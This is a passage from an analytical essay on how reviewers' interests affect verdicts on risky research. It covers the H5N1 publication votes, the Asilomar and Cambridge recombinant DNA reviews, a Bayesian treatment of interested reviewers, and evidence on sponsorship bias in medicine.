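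Sandman infers that Fouchier first wanted to attract interest in his study and then to calm people down. That is a guess about motives, but the change in his message is on record. This change gave the board equally good reason to revise its opinion and to want a disinterested expert's reading of the new data. The six dissenters studied the same revised manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's virus still appeared as dangerous as the natural strain.

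The vote on Kawaoka's paper suggests that the agenda did not decide everything. The same members heard the same speakers, and even Osterholm voted to publish. Keim explained that Kawaoka's team had started from a less dangerous virus. Members evidently could tell the two studies apart. But the vote on Fouchier's paper was close enough for the arrangements to matter, because it would have been a tie if three of the 12 members in the majority had changed their minds.

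The members also faced a different choice. In December they could recommend publishing the findings without the details. By March officials had essentially ruled that out, according to Maher in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, leaving members to choose between full publication and none. In its written instructions, HHS still asked to what extent the authors should share their results, but a recommendation for limited access meant little without a system to provide it. A member who ranked limited access first, full publication second and complete suppression last in both months would have voted to withhold the details in December and to publish them in March, even without learning anything new about the virus.

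Officials had grounds for dropping the option. The Geneva group had also judged it unworkable, and the editor of *Science*, Bruce Alberts, said that many people in government had worked hard on it and met all kinds of difficulties. But the board had no way to test whether a slower or more modest system might succeed. This supports the criticism that officials in the funder's own department decided which options were practical and the board had to choose among those, though it doesn't show that NIH rigged the vote.

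### Later reviews of dangerous virus research

On the first day of the March meeting, the government published a policy that told agencies to search the research they funded for experiments open to serious misuse. Fauci gave the senators his institute's first results. It had found no projects of concern among 404 by its own scientists, and ten grants of concern, seven of them on flu, among 381 outside grantees and contractors. The in-house scientists may have done lower-risk work, but the institute was judging its own staff and its own choice of grants. Agencies had to report their findings to the White House, but they reviewed the research they funded themselves. Keim told the hearing that the policy needed "external eyes".

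The NSABB was in a poor position to provide them. By July 2014 it had not met for more than two years, according to The Scientist's *Government Cracks Down on Biosecurity*, and eleven of its original members had lost their seats. One of them was Osterholm, who learned of his removal from the board's executive director, an NIH official. Because ten others also lost their seats, his removal is weak evidence that anyone was punishing him.

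That October the government stopped funding certain "gain-of-function" experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Such experiments give a virus new or stronger abilities. NIH then hired a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to study their risks and benefits. Its *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* cover a broad range of experiments on these viruses and also invite examples from other pathogens. This moved the analysis to an outside company with no flu laboratory of its own, but NIH was the client and still staffed the NSABB, which received the results.

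The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a framework that required a committee at HHS to review the riskiest proposals before NIH could fund them. This moved part of the decision out of NIH, but only to its parent department, and the committee saw only the proposals that NIH referred to it.

HHS did not publish the names of the committee's members. Secrecy can protect reviewers from harassment and applicants from rivals who might copy their ideas, but it also prevents outsiders from checking for conflicts of interest. Critics could work out what Wit Busza stood to gain from RHIC only because Brookhaven had named him. The public learned of the committee's first approvals, for new work by Kawaoka and Fouchier, only when *Science* reported them in February 2019.

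In May 2024 the White House science office issued a broader policy, to take effect a year later. Researchers would assess their own proposals first, followed by their universities and then the funding agency. The most dangerous work would also need departmental review. More people would look at each proposal, but the process would still start with the scientist seeking the money and end with the department providing it.

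Some senators wanted to separate review more clearly from funding, and in July 2024 Rand Paul introduced a bill to create a separate federal board with the power to block funding for high-risk experiments. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held the hearing published as *Risky Research* (2024) that same month. Of these schemes, only Paul's would have taken the final decision away from the agencies that fund the research.

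On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. NIH had to identify which of its own grants the order covered. The deadline passed in September without a new policy. The order took the immediate decision away from the funders by stopping the work, but it did not say who should review such experiments after the pause.

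## Independence from the profession: the recombinant DNA reviews

The collider panels consisted entirely of physicists, and the NSABB included a single retired judge. Recombinant DNA is the only one of the four cases in which people from outside the field eventually held a large share of the seats. But the first people to judge the danger were biologists who used the technique or hoped to use it.

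### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, was preparing to put genes from a tumour virus into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. She described the plan on a summer course, as Yi recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread a cancer gene among people, and insisted that Berg stop the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter.

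The decision lost Berg the credit for being the first to copy recombinant DNA in bacteria, which upset him. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the corridor from Berg, and Herbert Boyer in San Francisco did it using methods that Berg's department had helped to develop. They avoided tumour viruses. Another of Berg's students then joined them, without Berg's knowledge, and put frog DNA into bacteria.

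The following April, the National Academy of Sciences convened a study panel under Berg, and in July he and ten other scientists published their letter calling for a worldwide pause. At least four of the eleven had helped to develop the technique. Berg worked on animal viruses and Cohen on antibiotic resistance, and the pause restricted experiments of both kinds.

People rightly give extra weight to a statement that goes against the speaker's interest. The signers had nothing obvious to gain by frightening the public about their own research, so the letter is good evidence that they took the danger seriously, though not that the danger was real. Berg (1979) later told a senator that the signers had never been convinced of imminent disaster, but thought scientists should examine the question before going ahead at full speed.

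The sacrifice was also smaller than it looks. When Berg had stopped alone, rivals overtook him, but in 1974 he was asking them to stop too. Scientists who set their own limits might avoid stricter ones from politicians. *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber, 2025) quotes David Baltimore, another signer, telling colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in November 1974 that they were stuck "between self-interest of scientists and the public interest".

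The pause did not threaten all of the signers' interests. A month before the letter appeared in *Science*, Cohen had reported the technique to Stanford's licensing office as an invention, and the university applied for a patent in November. The pause delayed certain experiments, but the patent covered the general method, which would keep its value. Niels Reimers, who handled the patent for Stanford, knew that Cohen and Boyer had a potential conflict of interest. Cohen said that he was acting on the university's initiative and would not profit personally.

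A group that stops its own work has shown that it can take a warning seriously, but it may be less careful when deciding whether to start again, because by then its members have all been waiting to get back to the laboratory.

### Who came to Asilomar

Five scientists organised the conference that was to decide whether to end the pause. Berg, Baltimore and Richard Roblin had signed the letter. The others were Sydney Brenner, a British molecular biologist, and Maxine Singer of NIH. The National Academy of Sciences sponsored the meeting, and the National Science Foundation and NIH's cancer institute paid for it. These agencies also supplied most of the money for recombinant DNA research. NIH (1974) wrote to Berg that approving his request for funds quickly had been easy because the decision was entirely its own.

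Attendance was by invitation only. Berg and colleagues reported inviting people chosen by the session chairs, people who were using the technique or considering it, and experts on its hazards. They counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. Leber gives the same total but counts 16 journalists, three lawyers and one medical ethicist. On either count, scientists who might want to do the experiments far outnumbered everyone else who attended.

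The journalists could report what they heard, which made Asilomar more open than the NSABB's private meetings on bird flu. But the organisers published no proceedings. They taped the discussions and asked the Academy to forbid copying, because they had promised participants that the tapes were only for the archives.

Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of human beings and military uses of the technique. He thought the ethics and politics would obscure the technical discussion of hazards. The planners had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but he wanted to talk about eugenics and who should control the research, and they did not invite him. Signer belonged to a branch of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that had grown out of protests against the Vietnam War. According to Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes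 Underground*, the group's Boston chapter sent the participants an open letter arguing that they could not make such decisions without the public.

Baltimore had a reasonable case for a narrow agenda. The participants had less than four days to agree on rules for experiments that many of them wanted to begin at once, and nobody could yet engineer a human being. But even the narrow question was partly about values. At an earlier meeting at Asilomar in 1973, Francis Black of Yale had argued that scientists who believed in their mission to control cancer should accept some risk. He said that even five or ten deaths might be few compared with the lives saved. Berg warned the same meeting against playing "Russian roulette" with the welfare of people who relied on scientists' judgment. Biology could not settle that disagreement, and the people who might have died had no vote on it.

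The balance of specialists also mattered. Stanley Falkow, who studied bacteria, helped prepare the conference's proposals on plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into bacteria. He recalled that virologists' interests had heavily influenced the discussions, and complained that the strictest prohibitions fell on people who worked with microorganisms. Falkow had his own interest in saying this, but a meeting of scientists can still favour one branch of a profession without outsiders noticing.

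Most participants also voted without knowing about Stanford's patent application. Two weeks before the conference, Stanford officials discussed how it would look to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Berg worried that publicity about the application would derail the talks on safety. Robert Helling, who had worked on the first experiments with Cohen and Boyer, asked Cohen about it at Asilomar, and said that Cohen refused to discuss it. Some scientists there heard about the application, but it became widely known only later. The organisers could have told the other participants what Stanford stood to gain before asking for a show of hands, without excluding Cohen, who knew as much about the technique as anyone.

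### A committee inside NIH

In October 1974 NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, as the signers of the letter had requested. The committee first met immediately after Asilomar, and its job was to turn the conference's principles into detailed rules. All twelve original members came from universities, hospitals or research laboratories.

Several of them had a personal interest in the rules. David Hogness, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired the subcommittee that wrote the first draft. Falkow had been present in 1972 when Cohen and Boyer planned their collaboration. Roy Curtiss was developing a weakened strain of *E. coli* that could barely survive outside a laboratory. Strict rules could benefit his research by requiring other scientists to use such a strain.

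At a public hearing in 1976, Curtiss himself pointed out that people might think the researchers had vested interests in their own recommendations, and he suggested that NIH consult a wider group, including people from outside science. Outsiders had already had some effect by then. The committee had circulated a draft in the summer of 1975, and most of the people who wrote in called it too lax. It gave the revision to a new subcommittee, and in December the members compared three versions and voted on them item by item. According to NIH, its director, Donald Fredrickson, then put the result to another advisory body, which included experts in law and ethics. But Yi finds that the guidelines NIH issued in the summer of 1976 still followed the scientists' recommendations.

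The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that NIH had an irreconcilable conflict of interest, because it would regulate the research it funded. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* records that Watson, Baltimore and Cohen, who had all signed the 1974 letter, took the opposite view and asked NIH for a common standard.

LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the committee, defends the arrangement in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, *The Recombinant DNA Controversy*. NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for most of the research, so scientists who broke the rules risked losing their grants. The committee also met in public and published large volumes of its papers, and Fredrickson let it work without interference. Walters still sees good arguments for separating oversight from funding in future.

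His point about grants explains why a funder can enforce rules well, but not why it would write strict ones. The openness matters more in explaining strictness, because anyone could read the committee's decisions and complain, as the letter-writers of 1975 did.

### Nine residents of Cambridge

On 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued the guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build with P3 containment, the third of four levels. Mark Ptashne, a Harvard molecular biologist, had pressed for the laboratory, but some of his colleagues objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years, asked why scientists should do such work in one of the most crowded cities in the country. After a second hearing, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month pause on the riskier experiments, according to Science for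 the People's *Current Opinion*. It also asked for a review board.

James Sullivan, the city manager, chose the board, not Vellucci, and he explained his choice in a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976). Some people had proposed a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but Sullivan thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists, but he wrote that biologists were the people who disagreed, and that it would be extremely difficult to find any without preconceived views. He also mentioned the problems that arise when scientists with a "self interest in experimentation" control it. He therefore appointed residents from different parts of the city.

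Cramer, in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*, lists them:

- the city's health commissioner, as chair
- a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases
- a public health nurse and social worker
- a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board
- a structural engineer
- a businessman and former mayor
- a former city councillor
- a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee
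- Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban and environmental policy at Tufts University

According to Cambridge Day, none of the reviewers had experience of research in biology, though at least one was familiar with medicine. Scheffler describes Krimsky as aligned with Science for the People. Those sympathies could have biased him, but he had no career in biology at stake.

Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took more than four, meeting about twice a week. The members studied the NIH guidelines and questioned scientists from both sides. They could also hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for reports from their internal safety committees.

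In a report the city published in January 1977, the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research. It added conditions to NIH's, including health monitoring for laboratory workers. The council adopted the proposals in February with no votes against. Even Vellucci voted for them, after his own proposal for a ban had failed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. The new law prohibited P4 experiments, which needed the highest containment, and required laboratories to write a manual of their procedures. A permanent city committee would oversee the universities' own safety committees.

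The board thought its membership had made a difference. Its members wrote that they had been free of an "empathy factor", meaning worry that a ban would cost the universities money or drive good researchers away. A panel of biologists would have found that worry hard to ignore, because the researchers would have been their friends and competitors.

The Harvard Crimson reported that the result impressed both George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it. Wald's praise is more telling because the board had decided against him. The residents on the board had nothing to gain from the research, and one sympathised with its critics, so it is also reassuring that they reached much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar. The board had more than four months and many hostile witnesses to help it discover whether those scientists had badly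 understated the danger to protect their careers.

The test was imperfect. According to Cambridge Day, the supporters had both the better data and the more polished argument, and a lay panel may find it hard to tell them apart. The board also started from rules that biologists had written. It could add to them, but it had neither the time nor the training to write its own.

Leber thinks that later writers made too much of the episode. The ordinance mostly followed NIH's guidelines, and Harvard never used the new laboratory for P3 experiments, because NIH had relaxed its rules by the time the laboratory was ready. Krimsky went on to write one of the standard histories of the controversy, and reviewers accused him of bias. Leber is right that the board did not transform the rules, but the ordinance still restricted some scientists' work. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that it prohibited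 research he wanted to do, though the research was "legal by NIH" standards, and some Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space elsewhere.

### Lay members at NIH

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. In 1977 scientists from Science for the People warned Congress that researchers could hardly trust themselves to be altruistic about their own work, because they could too easily argue that it was the most important kind. The group's scientists wanted the committees that reviewed this work to include people other than virologists and molecular geneticists.

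Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* describes how this could happen without dishonesty. Many scientists value their work because they believe it helps people, so they have an incentive to believe that new technology generally does. That belief affects how they weigh speculative benefits against speculative risks. The group had strong political views about genetics, which could have distorted its own estimates in the opposite direction. But its proposal did not depend on those estimates, because it would be a sensible precaution even if the research was safe.

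In 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, enlarged the advisory committee to 25 members, about a third of them non-scientists. Ray Thornton, a former congressman, became chair. According to the National Library of Medicine, Berg and several other scientists protested that laypeople would not understand the complex science. Fredrickson had the same fear.

Berg was by then tired of regulation in general. In his letter to the senator, he called himself "unalterably and unequivocally opposed" to any law on the research. He complained that local committees wasted months on experiments they understood too little, and warned that scientists were leaving for other countries. He wrote that his early fears had "long been dissipated" and that society now had more to fear from government interference than from recombinant DNA.

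The enlarged committee did not behave as Fredrickson had feared. NIH began easing its rules before the new members could have had much influence, but it eased them fastest in the early 1980s, when those members were well established. The committee also reviewed large-scale production plans that companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted voluntarily, because no other agency was ready to. Fredrickson changed his mind about the lay members when he saw that they helped calm the political dispute.

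This is weaker evidence than the Cambridge board provides. Scientists still held about two thirds of the seats, so the lay members could rely on colleagues who understood the experiments but could not have outvoted them. Still, the arrangement met Berg's objection in practice, because the non-scientists did not have to master every technical detail to ask who would bear the risk or to notice when an expert was more confident than the evidence justified.

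In 1980 and 1981 some of the scientists who had organised Asilomar wanted to abolish the committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. Baltimore and a colleague proposed turning the rules into recommendations, and Berg supported the proposal. Thornton and Fredrickson relaxed the rules further but kept the committee. Walters thinks this reassured the public while giving scientists expert advice. He also estimates that Asilomar and the committee together delayed research by at most two or three years. Walters had served on the committee he was judging, but his estimate is modest enough that even some critics of the rules might accept it.

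### The race to clone insulin

Some scientists were acquiring much larger stakes in the outcome while they argued for looser rules. Boyer founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976, two months before NIH issued its guidelines. Cohen advised Cetus, another biotechnology company, while campaigning against laws to control the research. That August, Fredrickson (1976) told the advisory committee that Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on work that NIH had paid for. Walter Gilbert of Harvard helped to found Biogen in 1978, and Ptashne later founded the Genetics Institute.

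The insulin gene was the most valuable early target for cloning, and the race to clone it tested whether scientists would follow their own rules. In January 1977 a researcher in Howard Goodman's laboratory in San Francisco began to clone the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had approved but not yet certified for use. The laboratory discovered the breach on 4 February, but its scientists kept working with the clones into March. They showed that one clone contained insulin sequences, and eventually destroyed the clones. A writer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory around this time found that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

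Stanford had argued that its patent could help enforce NIH's guidelines, because companies would have to follow them as a condition of their licences. Yi considers the breach evidence that patents did little to control the technology. But the offenders worked in a university, not a licensed company, so the breach is a poor test of Stanford's argument. It is much better evidence that the prospect of a discovery, and of the money that might follow, could weaken a profession's respect for rules its own members had written.

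Genentech found a legal way around the rules. NIH's strictest conditions applied to natural DNA from animals and people, because it might contain hidden viruses. Boyer therefore paid chemists to build an artificial gene, which contained no unknown fragments. In 1978 the company announced that it had made human insulin in bacteria. The rules had led a commercial researcher to a safer method, an outcome that neither the critics nor the defenders had predicted.

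NIH began to relax its guidelines for DNA from higher organisms late that year. Yi believes that the pressure for private ownership contributed, but there were also good scientific reasons. Biologists had discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain extra stretches that bacteria cannot remove, so a stray animal gene in *E. coli* was unlikely to make a working protein. Years of experiments had also caused no known harm. Scientists with a financial interest in looser rules would have made the same recommendation as scientists who had read the new evidence, and some scientists belonged to both groups.

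In 1979 Charles Weiner, an MIT historian who interviewed many of the participants, objected when biologists said they had acted politically in warning of the risks but were acting scientifically in playing them down. He said the public was bound to find that self-serving. A few lay members who had seen the same evidence could argue for relaxing the rules more convincingly than a large group of biologists with shares in a company.

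The defenders were right about the physical danger. The National Library of Medicine found that three decades of research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic germ. The early caution was still reasonable, because in 1974 nobody had the evidence that later removed the fear. The critics' concern about money also proved justified. They had wanted Asilomar to discuss who would control the technology and who would benefit, and within five years several leading researchers had companies. One scientist who had attended the conference later complained that it had done "little or nothing" about the effect of big business on universities. A broader panel in 1975 might not have changed that, but it would have been more likely to ask about the patent.

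### Wooden pipes and tax revenue

Cambridge's lay oversight nearly disappeared after the argument died down. In 1978 the council accidentally repealed its ordinance, and by the following spring the permanent committee had lost too many members to function. The city rediscovered both problems in 1980, when Biogen asked to open a laboratory there.

Sullivan revived the committee, and members of the original review board met again to question the company. They found that many buildings near Biogen's site used wooden sewer pipes that were more than a hundred years old and leaked into basements. Nobody yet knew whether the laboratory would connect to them. Biogen confirmed that it would sterilise its waste before releasing it. A committee of molecular biologists meeting near Washington would have had little reason to think about the pipes under one neighbourhood. The question also mattered in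 practice, because in June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink. The company said the organism was not dangerous.

Companies disliked uncertainty more than regulation. One Biogen executive preferred Cambridge to its neighbours because the dispute over the research had already taken place there. The Genetics Institute tried to set up in Somerville, which had no rules, and gave up after 200 residents came to a meeting and the city considered a ban. Scheffler argues that local rules helped make the Boston area the densest cluster of biotechnology in the world, and counts ninety communities there with such rules by 2024. The companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, which may explain more of the growth than the rules do. The exodus Berg had predicted did not happen there.

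None of the residents on the 1976 board depended on biology for a living, but the city's own interests had since changed. Cambridge had lost much of its manufacturing, and a 1980 state law limited how much it could raise from taxes on homes, so it now needed the companies' money. Before a 1982 vote on a new site for the Genetics Institute, Vellucci privately told the company's chief executive, "I'm going to roast you [...] but don't worry I want you here." When Biogen opened its pilot plant the next year, he joked that its treasurer was already on the way to the city's offices with the taxes.

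## How much an interested reviewer's verdict is worth

The table compares who chose the reviewers in each case, who paid, who took part and what they stood to gain.

| | RHIC (1999) | LHC (2003 and 2008) | H5N1 papers (2011–2012) | Recombinant DNA (1974–1978) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selected the reviewers | The laboratory's director | CERN's management; for the final check, CERN's scientific advisory committee | The US health department, which includes NIH | Leading biologists (Asilomar); NIH (its committee); the city manager (Cambridge) |
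| Who paid | No payment disclosed; the collider's funder also supported the members' research | CERN employed four of the five main reviewers in 2008 | NIH, which had funded the experiments, ran and staffed the board | NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for Asilomar; NIH ran its own committee |
| Who sat | Four physicists | Physicists: one of six from CERN in 2003, at least four of five in 2008, then five from outside its staff | Mostly academic scientists, with one retired judge | Mostly biologists at first; nine residents in Cambridge; later about one-third non-scientists at NIH |
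| Their stakes | Data, planned experiments, published opinions | Jobs and the laboratory's main project | Good relations with NIH; for some, freedom in their own field | Research and, for some, patents or companies; the Cambridge residents had no careers in biology |
| Verdict | No reason to delay | No basis for concern | Withhold the details, then publish both papers | Pause, then proceed with safeguards |
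| Change forced by outsiders | The panel corrected its risk figures | Theorists' doubts about Hawking radiation led to a further argument | None by critics; a WHO meeting led to the second vote | A stricter NIH draft, extra rules in Cambridge, lay members at NIH |

In all four cases the reviewers eventually let the work or its publication go ahead. Nobody can tell why from the verdicts alone, because interested reviewers might have approved it whatever the evidence, and disinterested reviewers would also have approved it if it was safe. The value of an approval depends on how likely the same reviewers would have been to object to a dangerous experiment.

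### What a verdict of "safe" adds

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The numbers in this example are illustrative and not estimates for any of the four cases.

Suppose that, before the review, an experiment has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Anna has no stake in it. She says "safe" 95% of the time when an experiment is safe and 10% of the time when it is dangerous. Ben needs the experiment for his career. He says "safe" 99% of the time when it is safe, but also 60% of the time when it is dangerous. Carl always says "safe".

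If Anna says "safe", the chance of danger becomes:

(0.01 × 0.10) ÷ (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

The first part is the chance that the experiment is dangerous and Anna misses it. The part after the division sign is the chance that she says "safe" at all. The same calculation for all three reviewers gives these results:

| Reviewer | Says "safe" when it is safe | Says "safe" when it is dangerous | Chance of danger after "safe" | Chance of danger after "dangerous" |
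|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95% | 10% | 0.1% | 15% |
| Ben | 99% | 60% | 0.6% | 29% |
| Carl | 100% | 100% | 1% | He never says it |

Ben's approval lowers the chance that an experiment is dangerous by about 40%, while Anna's lowers it by about 90%. But an objection from Ben would be more alarming than one from Anna, because he hardly ever objects to a safe experiment. Out of 100,000 such experiments, 1,000 would be dangerous. Ben would object to 400 of those and to 990 safe ones, so 29% of his objections would be right. Anna would object to 900 dangerous experiments but also to 4,950 safe ones, so only 15% of her objections would be right.

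The biologists' call for a pause in 1974 and the NSABB's first verdict were both objections of this kind. The same reasoning applies to critics, so a lifelong opponent of colliders who studies one and finds it safe is more persuasive than a physicist who has waited ten years for its data.

Carl's verdict adds nothing, even if he is honest and happens to be right. If earlier physics had already settled whether the LHC was safe, as John Ellis seems to have meant by a "foregone conclusion", the chance of danger was far below 1% before the reviews began. In that case the earlier physics is the reason for confidence, and the reviews should not count as a second reason.

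Scientists themselves discount the verdicts of other professions that review their own work. Calogero, in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2000), describes particle physicists who were inclined to tell the public to leave collider safety to them, though some of them insisted that biologists needed oversight when manipulating genes.

### Reviewers who share mistakes

Suppose a second reviewer, Dora, is as reliable as Anna. If they make mistakes independently and both say "safe", the chance of danger falls from 0.106% after Anna's verdict to about 0.01% after Dora's. But if Dora relies on Anna's calculations, she might miss 90% of the dangers Anna misses and agree with 99% of Anna's correct approvals. Her approval would then lower the chance only to 0.097%.

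Reviewers waiting for data from the same machine have the same reason to overlook the same danger, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If their mistakes were independent, a large enough panel could make up for its members' interests. The chance of danger after five reviewers like Ben all said "safe" would then be about 0.08%, slightly lower than after Anna's verdict alone. The LHC reviews had a further problem, because the later panels relied on the paper by Giddings and Mangano.

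Several rounds of review can miss even a simple mistake. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test. Johnson quotes the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, who was "dumbfounded" that his engineers had missed a simple balance of forces. They missed it in the design and again in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002. Self-interest is an unlikely explanation, because the engineers had every reason to want the magnet to work.

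Agreement is also weaker evidence when people keep their doubts to themselves. In his 2008 talk to CERN staff, Ellis asked anyone who thought microscopic black holes would be stable to raise a hand, then reminded them that he was holding a laser. *The Black Hole Case* presents this as a sign that dissent was unwelcome. Ellis laughed as he said it and may only have been joking, but a show of hands in front of a senior colleague is still a poor way to find out what physicists privately believe.

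Different arguments can rest on the same mistake too. Defenders of RHIC argued that dangerous strangelets probably did not exist, that the collider was very unlikely to make one, and that cosmic rays had done no visible harm. An eminent colleague suggested that Calogero multiply the three small probabilities together, but Calogero thought this was wrong. Whether such strangelets exist and whether a collider could make them both depend on how hundreds of quarks behave together, which physicists cannot calculate reliably. If the quarks behave unexpectedly, both arguments could fail.

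The cosmic-ray evidence raises a different problem, because it is a second estimate of the same risk. Calogero compares it to drawing from a box with one black ball and one white ball. Theory gives a one-in-two chance of drawing black, and a record of past draws also suggests one in two. It would be wrong to multiply the two figures and conclude that the chance is one in four.

### Measured effects in medicine

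Nobody can measure how often a reviewer like Ben misses a danger to the whole world, because there have been too few reviews of such dangers. Medical researchers, by contrast, have thousands of studies and votes to compare.

In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies paid for in other ways. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (95% confidence interval 19% to 51%). Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers covered harmful side effects, too few to show a difference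 in either direction.

Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies did not differ from other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or chose which outcomes to report. Sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, but their conclusions were 17% less likely to agree with their results. They concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that standard checks do not detect. Part of the gap in favorable results could have an innocent explanation, since a company may pay for a trial only when it already has good reason to expect the drug to work.

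These percentages do not directly show how much less a sponsored verdict is worth. Suppose independent reviewers call a product safe 70% of the time when it is safe and 7% of the time when it is not. If sponsorship raised both figures by 34%, they would become about 94% and 9%. A "safe" verdict would still be ten times as likely for a safe product as for a dangerous one, so it would be just as informative. It would lose value only if sponsorship increased wrong approvals by a larger proportion than correct ones. The Cochrane review measured how often sponsored studies were favourable, but had no separate record of which products worked.

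Votes on expert committees more closely resemble the four reviews. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 people who advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs between 1997 and 2011. Compared with members who had no ties, members with a financial interest only in the company whose product was under discussion had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, and those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, which was not a clear difference.

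If a member without ties had an even chance of voting for the company, these ratios would imply about a 60% chance for someone with an exclusive tie and 83% for someone on its advisory board. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* also found that members who owned part of the company, or gave paid talks for it alone, tended to vote more favourably. Members who received fees from both the company and its competitors were less likely to vote for it than members without ties. These are correlations, and a company may recruit advisers who already like its products. But a tendency to favour the company still matters to someone deciding how much to trust a vote, even if the money didn't cause it.

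Earlier studies had found that conflicts of interest had little practical effect on the decisions of FDA advisory committees. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported on a study by Public Citizen, an American consumer group, of 221 meetings between 2001 and 2004. The group found a "weak relationship" between some conflicts and votes, and calculated that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the outcomes. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes later research with similar findings.

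These findings are compatible with Pham-Kanter's, because a tie can sway one member without changing the majority. At the median meeting in her study, about 13% of those present had a reported conflict, which is about two people on a committee of 15. All four members of the RHIC panel had a stake, so there was no disinterested majority to outvote them. The reassuring evidence about FDA committees therefore applies poorly to a panel whose members all want the same result.

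The finding about ties to several companies is also hard to apply to high-risk experiments, because several ties balance a reviewer only when the interests behind them conflict. An adviser who works for two rival drug companies gains little by favouring one of them, but a physicist with experiments at two colliders would lose both if a panel found that such collisions were dangerous.

Other differences make the size of any effect hard to guess. The studies measured financial ties, but the collider reviewers mostly had data, careers and reputations at stake. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity* treats "intellectual bias", meaning a member's prior convictions, as a separate problem from money. Drug advisers can also expect to survive a mistaken approval, so they have less reason for caution than someone judging a threat to the whole planet.

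Some people in the comparison group may also have hidden ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examine FDA committee members who speak for the public but are active in groups that take drug companies' money. If earlier studies counted such people as having no ties, they may have underestimated the effect of conflicts of interest. The medical evidence is a good reason to expect reviewers tied to one side to lean somewhat toward it, but not to assume that they would approve 60% of dangerous experiments, as Ben does.

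### When outsiders can check the argument

A physicist might reply that reviewers' conflicts of interest don't matter if the reviewers publish their reasoning. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what its author hoped to gain, and anyone who has followed every step no longer has to trust the author.

Before the first atomic bomb test, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a project leader, reportedly said in an interview published in 1959 that he would have stopped the test if the chance was more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent found no such estimate in the scientists' technical report. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, thought Compton had made up the number and that it was far too high. The report did give convincing physical reasons why the fire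 would not spread, and a reader who checked them would have been better informed than one who trusted Compton's figure.

*The Black Hole Case* argues that few people had both the training and the incentive to check the paper by Giddings and Mangano. Many of those who did were particle physicists who also wanted the LHC to run. Everyone else had to rely on the checkers' word, so the checkers' own interest in the outcome mattered too.

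Checking the steps in an argument is also easier than noticing what its author left out. A company can test its drug against a weak competing drug in an otherwise flawless trial, and standard checks of the trial's methods will find nothing wrong. Similarly, a physicist can calculate the risk of one disaster correctly and never consider another. Readers who have checked every step themselves can ignore the author's interests when judging those steps, but those interests may still have affected which dangers the author examined.

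### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even an argument that has satisfied its checkers may contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that a calculated risk applies only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full risk is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

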